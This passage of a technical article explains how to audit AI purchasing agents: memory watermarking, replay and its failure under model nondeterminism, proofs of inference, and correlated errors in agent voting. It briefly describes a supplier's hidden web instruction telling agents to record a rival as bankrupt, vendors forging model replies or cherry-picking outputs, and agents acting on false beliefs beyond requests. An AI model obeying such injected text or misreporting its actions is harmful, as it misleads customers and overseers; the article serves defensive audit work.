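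Chen and colleagues then ran 30 live tasks with five agents each and changed a requirement after the planning step. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a central service that kept the same links. A system that only refreshed its memory acted on the old plan every time. The comparison put this system at a disadvantage, because it refreshed its memory after the agent had already chosen its action. When the refresh came first, the agent chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks, but none of those tasks succeeded because a later agent still had the old information and undid the correct action.

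On simulated mobile networks, PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action, and was faster than PlanFence only when inputs changed no more than about once per action. When relevant inputs changed twice a second and a new plan took two seconds to write, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions.

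The guarantee depends on the links being honest and complete. If nobody declares supplier B's quote as relevant, PlanFence doesn't check it. Chen and colleagues also assume that the owner of each input answers truthfully, which a vendor might not. The customer could instead ask for a dictionary proof under a witnessed head. Up-to-date inputs don't guarantee good decisions. In a control test without changes, two of 30 recorded decisions were wrong.

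The same links are useful after a deletion. If m5 named the finance manager, the links show which summaries and notes drew on m5 and may repeat the name. MemLineage, a related system that Saidi describes, follows such links to stop untrusted sources from justifying sensitive actions.

### When only a snapshot survives

Sometimes the log is gone and only a copy of the memory store remains, for example after a leak or a move to another company. Names and version numbers in the copy prove little, because whoever holds it could have edited them. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) hides a signal in the choices an agent makes as it writes its memory.

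Many of those choices are arbitrary. The agent could write m7 as "cheaper but delivers short" or "costs less but ships incomplete orders". MemMark asks the model for four acceptable versions with a weight for each, then selects one in these steps:

1. It divides a range of numbers among the versions in proportion to their weights.
2. It takes a number that encodes part of a hidden message.
3. It shifts that number by an amount computed from a secret key and the context.
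4. It chooses the version whose part of the range contains the result.

A verifier who has the key can repeat the calculation and recover the message, which identifies the memory's owner. To anyone else, the choices look like ordinary random selection. MemMark also uses the choices of which entry to update and which older entry to link to.

For each choice, MemMark stores a commitment to the context, the options, their weights and the selected version. The context includes a hash of the prompt and the previous commitment. The commitments for one session form a Merkle tree with a signed root. MemMark keeps the data needed to repeat the choice with the memory entry, so "snapshot only" means a snapshot that still includes this data.

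Zhang and colleagues tested MemMark on ten long conversations with two memory systems and three language models. From an untouched snapshot, a verifier with the right key recovered all 40 bits of the hidden message. With a wrong key, it recovered about 15% in the main test and 20.5% in a more detailed breakdown, where the researchers would expect about 25% by chance. With signed metadata alone, it could recover nothing because that version contained no hidden message. When only part of an external log survived, the verifier recovered a roughly proportional share of the bits: 8% from a tenth of the log, 51% from half and 90% from nine tenths.

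They also tried nine kinds of interference. On one of the memory systems, the strongest edits to the stored records cut recovery to 47% on average, and the verifier reported that commitments no longer matched. When they deleted records, the remaining ones still verified completely, and the verifier reported missing entries. The verifier can't distinguish an authorised deletion from tampering, though keeping a signed tombstone (a record of the deletion) with the snapshot would help.

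The effect on the agent's work was small overall. Scores on questions about the conversations averaged 99.6% of their original level. They rose slightly with one memory system and fell with the other. In one configuration, however, the share of relevant evidence the agent retrieved fell from 59.7% to 53.3%.

MemMark would take a long time to become useful for the purchasing agent. In one configuration, each choice carried about 0.048 bits, so 40 bits needed roughly 840 choices. An agent that writes eight entries a week could take many months to make that many choices. The verifier also needs the secret key, so the customer must either get it from the vendor or rely on a third party that holds it.

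None of the nine attacks removed the extra data from every entry. If a thief copied only the text of the memories, the verifier would presumably have nothing to check. The extra data also includes the alternative wordings, so a vendor erasing the finance manager's name from m5 would have to erase it from those wordings too.

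## Why replaying the record does not reproduce the agent

An auditor can check a payments ledger by starting from the opening balances, applying every payment in order and comparing the result with the closing balances. The same method is unreliable for an agent. A fresh copy of the purchasing agent, given the same starting memory and inputs, may well write something other than m0 to m7, even if the log is complete and accurate.

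Shared ledgers depend on this kind of repetition. Every participant applies the rule

f(s, i) = s′

where s is the current state, i the next input, s′ the new state and f a fixed function. Participants that start from the same state and apply the same inputs in the same order must end in the same state, an arrangement called state machine replication. He and Yu (2026), in *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, point out that the correctness proofs of standard agreement protocols such as Paxos assume it.

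### Replay as an audit method

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) uses this assumption to audit computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of its inputs and messages. An auditor feeds the logged inputs to a reference copy of the software and compares the copy's messages with those in the log.

Suppose a server has ten units of storage to lend, and its log shows that it granted eight units to one client and then five to another before the first had returned any. The reference software would have kept the second client waiting, so the mismatch proves the server broke the rules. Neither client could have noticed alone, because each grant looked correct by itself. The auditor can use the reference software in place of a written list of rules.

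PeerReview requires correct computers to behave deterministically. It also can't detect whether a computer recorded its outside inputs accurately. A faulty weather station could log a light breeze as a gale, and the replay would still match the log.

In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues extended the method to unmodified software by running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The recorder logs every event that could make two runs differ, such as the exact moment of a timer signal. The researchers tested the system on the online game Counter-Strike and detected all 26 cheats they had downloaded, without knowing how any of them worked. Recording lowered the frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of log per hour.

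The auditor doesn't have to trust the recorder. If a player alters the game, the replay fails however the player falsifies the recording, because no run of the genuine game can produce the messages that the other players received.

A vendor could run the purchasing agent in a virtual machine that supports replay. But the model usually runs on another company's servers, so its replies would enter the virtual machine as outside inputs. A successful replay would show that the vendor's code handled each reply correctly, but not that the model gave those replies. To check that by replay, the auditor would have to run the model again.

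### Why the model's reply changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to give the same reply.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why hosted models still vary. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In 64-bit floating point, adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A model adds long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. Another customer's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a probability. If two tokens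 are almost equally probable, that change can make the model output a different one, which then affects everything it writes afterwards.

Repeated runs of the same model on the same input can differ substantially. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent one question 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, when only the processors and the number of requests handled together changed. *Deterministic Replay* (2026), on the engineering blog tianpan.co, reports at second hand that accuracy can vary by up to 15% between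 runs.

Small differences accumulate over a long run. If an agent repeats each step exactly with a probability of 99%, and the steps are independent, it repeats a run of 100 steps with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Some of these differences are harmless. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) cites studies in which repeated agent runs took different paths early on but did not necessarily reach different results.

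The world also changes between the original run and the replay. Supplier A's website may now list the pumps at €12,400. The model provider may have updated the model under the same name, or withdrawn it.

A mismatch on replay therefore no longer proves a fault. If the auditor's copy of the agent chooses a different supplier from the one in the log, the vendor may have falsified the log, or a rounding difference may have changed one word. He and Yu suggest requiring actions that are compatible in meaning instead of identical states, but that also presents difficulties.

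### What this does to ledgers that re-execute

Some proposed ledgers for agents settle disputes by rerunning the computation. In *AGNT2* (2026), Ruan and Zhang design a network on which agents with different owners hire and pay each other. A computer called the sequencer orders the transactions and publishes a root hash of the resulting state. Anyone then has an hour to rerun a batch of transactions. If the rerun gives a different root, the sequencer loses a deposit. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an honest observer needs 8 to 12 minutes in the worst case to find and prove a false root.

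Checking a ledger by rerunning its operations works only if every rerun gives exactly the same bits, so Ruan and Zhang forbid those operations from reading a clock or using uncontrolled random numbers. These rules work for ordinary payments but not for language models, so the design excludes the models' outputs from what a rerun can check.

A small program beside each agent signs a record of each job. The record includes the time and hashes of the input, the output and the agent's software package. If the agent is an ordinary program, an auditor can fetch the stored input, run the package again and compare the outputs. Ruan and Zhang describe this audit as "unavailable" for a language model running at a temperature above zero.

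Suppose the purchasing agent had used AGNT2 to hire another agent to compare the two suppliers, and that agent had recommended supplier B. A rerun could prove that the ledger released the fee only after a reply arrived, but not that the advertised model wrote the reply, or that supplier B hadn't paid the hired agent's owner to write it. Ruan and Zhang rely on reputation and the consequences of losing it to discourage such deception, and leave a procedure for judging complaints about it to later work.

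Even with their condition about temperature, the audit can fail for hosted models. It compares outputs byte by byte, so at temperature zero, rounding differences could still make it flag an honest reply as fraud. The software package's hash also doesn't cover the model if the package only sends requests to a model elsewhere.

AGNT2 also requires the network to keep full messages for only four hours, the longest period in which anyone can raise a challenge. An auditor who arrives a month later may find only the hashes. Ruan and Zhang have built and measured parts of the system, but they have only designed the contract that would verify a disputed step.

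### State outside the record

Replay also assumes that the record holds the agent's whole state, but the purchasing agent's memory and log leave out much of what determines its next step. The most important omission is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, which fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) changes. The serving software also affects the next step, since it may store the weights at lower precision to save memory or reuse calculations from an earlier request.

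An agent vendor is often itself the customer of a model provider and sees little of this:

| Part of the state | Can its holder commit to it by hash? | What a customer of a hosted model usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, retrieved memories and tool definitions | Yes | What it sent, but not instructions the provider may add |
| Weights, including fine-tuning | Yes | A model name, sometimes with a version |
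| Temperature, seed and other settings | Yes | The settings it requested |
| Serving software and its configuration | Yes | Nothing |
| Type and number of processors | Yes, as a logged description | Nothing |
| Other requests processed at the same time | Only if the server logs every batch | Nothing |
| Stored calculations from earlier requests | In principle, but they are large and short-lived | At most, how much of the prompt they covered |
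| Websites and outside databases | Only the responses received | The responses |

A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can commit to the weights of a model with 70 billion two-byte weights (140 GB) in under three minutes. The hash can later show whether the file has changed, but not whether the server used that file for a particular request. Hardware attestation could provide some evidence that it did.

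A model's name is weak evidence of which weights are running. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that the outputs of 11 differed measurably.

Logged settings can also mislead, because the software may send different settings from those the developer requested. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends logging both. It also warns that a seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers, doesn't guarantee that a service will repeat its output. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

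Hidden state can affect a replay even in a simulated world. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines archived failures from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. When the researchers compared states strictly, the method of reconstructing a run made a difference in 26 cases. When they ran fixed code and checked only the final database and test result, four differences remained and one case went unmeasured. An agent that continues from the reconstructed state may depend on something the looser check ignored, so that check isn't necessarily better.

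### Replaying only the code

The most practical fix is to record every model reply and tool result during the original run. The replay then uses these saved outputs and reruns only the ordinary code between model and tool calls, so the model doesn't have to produce the same replies again.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a proxy that records all of an agent's outside communication, so that the run can be replayed with no network access. In 250 replays of five workloads, every replay was faithful, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. Both results are largely expected, because the replay reads saved replies instead of waiting for a model to produce them.

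The replay software can find the right reply by comparing hashes of requests. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the hash for a model call covers the instructions, the user's messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it covers the tool's name and arguments. In strict mode, the software stops at the first event that differs from the log.

In the pump dispute, the auditor would start the vendor's code with the saved model replies. If the code then requests a payment of €11,800 to supplier A, it agrees with m5. If it requests €12,800, either the log is false or the vendor has supplied different code. A mismatch is evidence again, provided that four conditions from *Repair or Resample?* (2026) hold:

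- The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same.
- The code always does the same thing with the same state and input.
- The record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
- The replay checks each request's content and position before returning a saved result.

The third condition fails if, for example, the recorder saves the model's replies but not the tools' results. The replay then has to call the tools again, and a purchasing agent could pay supplier A a second time. *NovaFabric* (2026) claims determinism only for replays that use stored model responses, not for running an agent live again.

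*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) has developers mark each point where the agent calls a model or tool or chooses what to do next. Recording took a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per call. At that size, the 9,412 model calls in the vendor's monthly log would need about 14 MB, though a real agent's long prompts would take more. Twenty replays produced no differences. But the models were simulated, so the test shows that the replay software works and doesn't show whether replay can reproduce a real model's behaviour.

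Chronicle doesn't check calls that the developer forgot to mark, and these run live during a replay. It counts calls to each marked point, so it detects a missing call but not two calls of different kinds that run in swapped order. It doesn't yet capture tool calls that run in parallel.

Chronicle can also run one part of the agent with new code while taking the rest from the record. An engineer could use this to find out whether a stricter approval check would have stopped the payment in m5. Chawla and Koul tested it on six small incidents, including one in which an agent sold about $190,000 of shares when the request was for about $1,000. They made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests caught every change that let the original unsafe action through. They wrote the incidents and the tests together, so detection may be less reliable on real failures.

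Replaying a logged step this way proves that the given code turns the recorded model replies into the recorded actions, which *Proof of Execution* (2026) calls internal consistency. A vendor could invent a model reply stating that the finance manager had approved the payment, and the replay would still match the record. If the model provider signed a hash of each request and reply, the vendor could no longer invent a reply without the provider's help.

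### Making the model repeat itself

If an auditor does need to rerun the model, engineers can remove the effect of other customers' requests on the output. Batch-invariant inference performs the additions for each request in the same order, however many requests the server handles together. Thinking Machines Lab repeated its 1,000 requests this way, and all the answers were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower. In the company's test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Mandl and colleagues mention two newer approaches that may reduce the slowdown. LLM-42 checks outputs after producing them, and CoRun adds padding so that the calculations always have the same shape.

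A company that runs its own model may not need special software to replay it exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

If everything relevant is fixed, byte-for-byte comparison works again. A match shows that the stated weights, prompt, settings and seed produce the logged reply. If the replies differ, at least one of those is wrong, or the serving software or processors are different. The auditor needs the weights to run this test, so for most closed models the provider has to do the rerun and the auditor has to trust the result.

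Repeatable inference also allows dispute procedures that take less computation. *opML* (2024) describes a system in which a server runs a model at normal speed and posts the result. If someone objects, the two sides repeatedly halve the computation to find the first instruction on which they disagree, and a blockchain executes only that instruction. For a trillion instructions, this takes about 40 halvings. Preparing a whole model for this procedure uses a lot of memory and time, so opML divides the dispute into phases and runs much of it at nearly normal speed. An unchallenged result proves little about a logged step unless someone with access to the model was checking.

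### Testing whether a reply is plausible

An auditor who has the weights but can't reproduce the rounding can test whether the model could plausibly have written a reply. The auditor gives the model the logged prompt and reply, then reads off the probability of each token in the reply. This is usually faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

Suppose a reply has 260 tokens and the vendor claims to have used temperature zero. If 258 were the model's top-ranked token and the other two were almost tied for the top, rounding explains the difference. If 30 ranked far lower, the reply probably came from another model or someone edited it. At higher temperatures, the auditor has to compare all the tokens' probabilities with those expected from random sampling, which requires more text.

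Passing the replay test shows only that the reply is typical of the model. If someone changes "requested approval" to "received approval" in the log, the new sentence may still be one the model could easily have written. The vendor could also run the model 50 times and log the reply it liked best, which would be genuine and would pass the test. Fixing the random seed before the prompt is known would make this kind of selection harder, if the auditor can also repeat the random draws.

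A customer without the weights can collect many replies from a service and compare their distribution with a reference, as Gao and colleagues did. This can reveal that the service is now running a changed model, but it can't establish which model wrote m7 last month.

### Proving the computation

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can verify a vector search without revealing the index, can also verify that a particular model produced a reply. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and later proves that those weights produced a particular reply to a given prompt. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the model or see the weights. The proof covers a version of the model rewritten for exact arithmetic, so the provider has to serve that version or show that its outputs match those of the model it does serve.

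In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took under 15 minutes to prove that one run of a model with 13 billion weights was computed correctly, and the proof was smaller than 200 kB. At 15 minutes each, proving the vendor's 9,412 monthly calls would take 98 days on one machine. Proving only the disputed steps would be feasible if the provider had kept the old weights and the exact inputs.

For a logged step, the proof ties a reply to specific weights and a specific prompt. If the provider used sampling, the proof must also cover the random draw, or the provider could choose a convenient reply. The proof does not establish that the prompt was true. If the vendor's software inserted a false statement that the finance manager had approved the payment, the provider could still honestly prove that the model ordered the payment in response.

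## Why agreement among model-driven copies proves less

When several computers hold the same payments ledger, an entry that most of them accept is usually safe to rely on. Suppose the customer, the vendor and the auditor each run an instance of the purchasing agent, with its own copy of the log and its own memory store. All three instances accept m7, the note that supplier A is cheaper but delivers less than ordered. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the payment computers' agreement, partly because models give varying replies. In addition, no rule can decide whether the note is valid, the three instances may make the same mistake, and their three keys may not belong to three different participants.

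### What a rule can reject

The rules of a payments ledger let every computer reject a double payment without asking anyone's opinion.

Such rules also work for part of an agent's log. If every payment lists its order, ordinary code can reject a second payment of €11,800 for the same pumps. It can also compare the order with the delivery note and find that two pumps are missing. But the agent's note "supplier A delivers short" generalises from one delivery. Code can check that this note has the right format and links to the delivery note in m6, but not whether the generalisation is true. The last two pumps may have been on a second lorry, for example.

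The recorder can reduce the problem by splitting the note into two entries. Code writes the first, such as "one of one deliveries was short", which anyone with the log can recompute. The second contains the agent's interpretation, which someone still has to judge.

In their June 2026 paper on post-deterministic systems, He and Yu replace the single correct result with a set of acceptable ones. A participant behaves correctly if

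(a, r) ∈ Adm(s, i, C, P, E)

Here a is the proposed action and r is the reasoning or evidence for it. Which pairs are acceptable depends on the system's state s, the instruction i, the observed context C, the policies P, and what the participant remembers and believes, E. In an ordinary ledger, the set of acceptable pairs has one member. For the purchasing agent it may have several, since ordering from supplier A and counting the pumps could be as acceptable as ordering from supplier B. Enough independent verifiers must certify that the proposal belongs to the set, which replaces comparing the participants' results. He and Yu call this a semantic quorum.

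The paper reports no experiments and leaves the formal definition of the set open. Until someone defines it, the verifiers have to use judgement, and verifiers that are models may misjudge in the same way. He and Yu list this "correlated reasoning failure" among eight kinds of failure that older theory doesn't capture well. In their example, three monitoring agents from one model family mistake a brief timeout for broken hardware, and all three trigger an unnecessary switch to backup machines.

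### Three votes, one mistake

Suppose each instance wrongly accepts a false note 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of the three accept it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If the instances share every error, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the second and third instances add nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored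 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlation can be converted into an equivalent number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does this with a standard formula from survey statistics:

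effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. That gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

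When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. But when Kohli allowed for the difficulty of each item, at least two thirds of the shortfall remained.

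Li and Hai's study is closer to the decision in the pump example, because its models had to approve or reject something. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They assume that each vote depends partly on a factor common to all the voters and partly on chance, with ρ measuring the strength of the common factor. If every voter is right with probability p, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

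Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. With p = 0.95, the formula gives 1.7%. An unlimited number of such models would therefore make more than twice as many errors as three independent ones. For repeated runs of one model, ρ averaged 0.84, which gives 3.6%, and the median was 1.00. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority hardly helped at all.

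Newer models won't necessarily be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing dissimilar models may help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The association was weak overall but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

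#### What a vote still adds

Correlated votes can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes 48 versions of one program, all written by AI agents. Single versions failed an average of 387 tests. When the researchers took the majority output of every possible group of three versions, the average fell to 131, although the versions shared many faults.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) reports that groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. If the same shares applied to the three instances, each with a 5% error rate, the majority would err about 3.2% of the time with mixed models and at least 3.7% with a single model.

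The customer can also require more than a simple majority. Li and Hai show that the best threshold rises with the loss from approving something bad, so a payment might need approval from all three instances. In their tests, setting the threshold this way reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and also allowing for shared errors brought the reduction to 16%. But shared errors make even unanimous approval less reliable. Three independent instances would all accept a false note about once in 8,000 cases, while three that share every error would do so once in 20.

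### One key, many instances

Consensus protocols count participants by their keys. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give the classical condition for agreement when some participants are Byzantine, meaning that they may lie or behave in any other way:

N ≥ 3B + 1

where N is the number of participants and B the number of Byzantine ones. Ten participants can therefore tolerate three.

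The vendor can start seven more instances of the purchasing agent in minutes and give each a new key. With the original three, that makes ten. If all ten can vote, the vendor controls eight of the votes, although the protocol counts ten separate participants. Public blockchains limit this kind of attack by making votes expensive. The customer and vendor could instead agree on one vote per organisation.

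Separate organisations may depend on the same model. If three firms rent it from one provider, an update can introduce the same fault into all three agents at once. Product names don't always reveal a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no published connection between the two.

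An attacker may not need any keys. Suppose supplier B hides an instruction on its website telling AI agents to record that supplier A is bankrupt. If all ten instances read the page and the instruction works on their model, that one instruction makes all ten faulty, and the system was designed to tolerate only three faults.

Giving the instances different sources makes this harder. One could read the suppliers' websites, another the official company register and a third only the log. Some evidence suggests that different inputs help even with a single model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers built on one model to identify speakers in council meetings. The classifiers received different inputs and made different errors, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

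Shared keys make several participants look like one. If someone copies the agent's directory to a second server, each instance may sign a different ninth log entry with the same key. The auditor sees a fork but can't tell whether the vendor was dishonest or careless.

Each instance should therefore have its own key, certified by its operator, and the log should record when the instance starts and stops. The certificate should also name the operator and the model, so that the auditor can group votes by them instead of counting keys. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, since two agents with the same model may differ in these.

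### Identical evidence, differing beliefs

Since instances will write different memories even from the same events, an alternative is to make only part of their state identical. In July 2026, He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, proposed a design called Epistemic State Replication. It divides an instance's state into two parts:

K = (L, B)

L is an evidence log of observations, transactions and outside events. A conventional consensus protocol keeps it identical on every machine. B is the instance's beliefs, such as summaries, plans and conclusions, which may differ from those of other instances. Each belief links to the evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it.

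An instance sends the others its important conclusions with their links, but not its full reasoning. The receiver fetches any missing sources and checks whether each conclusion contradicts its own beliefs. It may then accept the conclusion, repair it, reject it, set it aside or ask a person.

Two instances, A and B, count as compatible if

d(E(S_A), E(S_B)) ≤ ε

S_A and S_B are the full states of the two instances. The function E extracts what each state means for the agent's actions, d measures the distance between the results, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Suppose one instance has written "cheaper but delivers short" about supplier A, and the other has written "saves money, but count the pumps". If E extracts the preferred supplier and whether to count deliveries, it returns "supplier A, yes" for both notes, so the distance is zero.

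The result depends heavily on how developers build E. For E, He and Yu suggest rules, extraction into fixed fields, a trained classifier, a comparison of embedding vectors, or human review. Embeddings are risky here because they can place "the manager approved" close to "the manager has not approved".

Two instances that are each compatible with a third may not be compatible with each other. If A is within ε of B, and B is within ε of C, then A and C may be as far apart as 2ε. A small distance also doesn't show that a belief is true, because three instances that have all wrongly concluded that the manager approved the payment are perfectly compatible.

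### How far beliefs can drift apart

He and Yu prove a limit on the average distance between two instances that receive the same evidence and the same new conclusions. They assume that merging a new conclusion is contractive, meaning that it multiplies the distance by at most γ, a number below 1. Sampling, retrieval and mistakes by the checking software then add an average of at most δ:

d(t+1) ≤ γ × d(t) + δ

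After many merges, the average distance is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Two instances that start at a distance of 1 would be at most 0.33 apart on average after ten merges and 0.26 after twenty. The developers would need to set ε to at least 0.25 to expect compatibility in the long run.

That limit applies to the average, so a particular pair of instances can be much further apart. He and Yu derive a weaker limit for individual cases, under which the chance of a distance above 0.5 could still be as high as 50%. To be 95% sure of compatibility, the developers would have to allow a distance of 5, which every pair would meet if the scale runs only from 0 to 1.

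The limit is also very sensitive to γ. It rises to 1 at γ = 0.95 and to 5 at γ = 0.99. If merging increases disagreement even slightly, there is no limit. With γ = 1.1, two instances that start out identical could be 0.8 apart after ten merges.

#### Does merging bring beliefs closer?

Merging can have the opposite effect. Suppose both instances count every delivery from supplier A, but one believes the missing pumps were a warehouse mistake and the other believes supplier A cheats. E extracts only their plans, which are the same, so the distance between them is zero.

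Now both learn that supplier A has replaced its warehouse manager. The first instance decides it can stop counting, while the second continues. A contractive merge would have left the distance at zero for any γ, since γ × 0 = 0. The developers could treat the new difference as noise, but then δ would no longer be small. The problem is that E discarded the reasons for the plans, and those reasons determined how each instance responded to the news.

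He and Yu acknowledge that contraction is a strong assumption and shouldn't be expected of language models in general. They expect it only with a restricted vocabulary of concepts, fixed or audited checks, stable references to evidence, explicit rules for contradictions and a steady reduction in unsupported beliefs. Developers could test it by giving many pairs of instances the same new conclusion and measuring the distance between the instances in each pair before and after. Without such measurements, a value like 0.8 is a guess.

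### Removing a false belief

Restoring a database doesn't correct an agent that still remembers the wrong reason for changing it. In an example from He and Yu, an agent wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and shuts it down. An engineer restarts the database, but the agent reads its memory and shuts the database down again.

Their remedy is to roll back beliefs along with the system. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly inferred that the finance manager had approved all payments to supplier A. It then concluded that such payments need no further check. From the same approval and the quote in m2, it also concluded that the next order should go to supplier A. The rollback has four steps:

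1. Find every belief that depends on the false approval, directly or through other beliefs.
2. Ask the model whether any of them can stand on their remaining sources alone.
3. Deactivate the false belief and everything that depends on it.
4. Add the beliefs that passed step 2 as new entries with new links.

The agent loses the conclusion about checks but may still prefer supplier A based only on the quote. The evidence log doesn't change, so an auditor can still see what happened.

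He and Yu prove that every belief left active either has no recorded link to the false one or has passed the repair step. The proof relies on the links being complete. If the model used the false approval without listing it as a source, the resulting belief stays active. The repair step also relies on a model, which could generate a new justification for the same mistake. Rolling back beliefs also can't recover €11,800 from supplier A.

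#### One simulated run

The researchers He and Yu built a prototype and simulated five agents managing 100 cloud services. They injected false signs that a database had crashed, then reversed the resulting actions. Agents that kept their false beliefs made an average of 6.4 further errors per incident. When their beliefs were rolled back too, the average was 0.15. The system handled 12.4 decisions per second when agents sent only conclusions and links, compared with 2.6 when they sent their full reasoning.

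The researchers call these results illustrative and say they don't validate the design. The results come from a single recorded run, and the researchers didn't keep the exact prompts, model versions, temperature, random seed or rate of injected faults, so nobody can repeat the run or calculate its margin of error. The comparison also favors the new design, because agents that keep a false belief will obviously tend to act on it. Comparing the design with deleting just that belief, or with restoring an earlier memory store, would have been a harder test.

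In the published pseudocode, a simple majority vote of the instances is enough to approve an action. The five simulated agents used three models, two of them twice, so a mistake shared by two models could have produced a majority.

### When language models have to agree

Experiments suggest that language models are poor at reaching agreement, even on simple matters. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one result over another. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, explained them and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

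Without any adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Merely telling agents using the larger model that adversaries might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result. A single real adversary made success much rarer.

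Without adversaries, ordinary code could solve the task in one round by having every agent send a number and adopt the lowest. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in how the models coordinate. Both models are small, and stronger ones might do better. But real attackers might forge identities or send different messages to different agents, which the adversaries in the experiment couldn't do.

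Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with an even smaller model and then added a simple filter. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, the filter sorts them and removes a fixed number from each end. In one test with 15 honest agents, the filter removed six from each end:

| Adversaries | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
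| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but agreement is theoretically possible with up to seven adversaries among 22 agents, so the unfiltered agents failed well within that limit. The adversaries proposed extreme numbers, the kind the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that subtler proposals could evade it. The method also needs values that software can sort, so it could discard an absurd price for pumps but couldn't find the middle of several opinions about supplier A.

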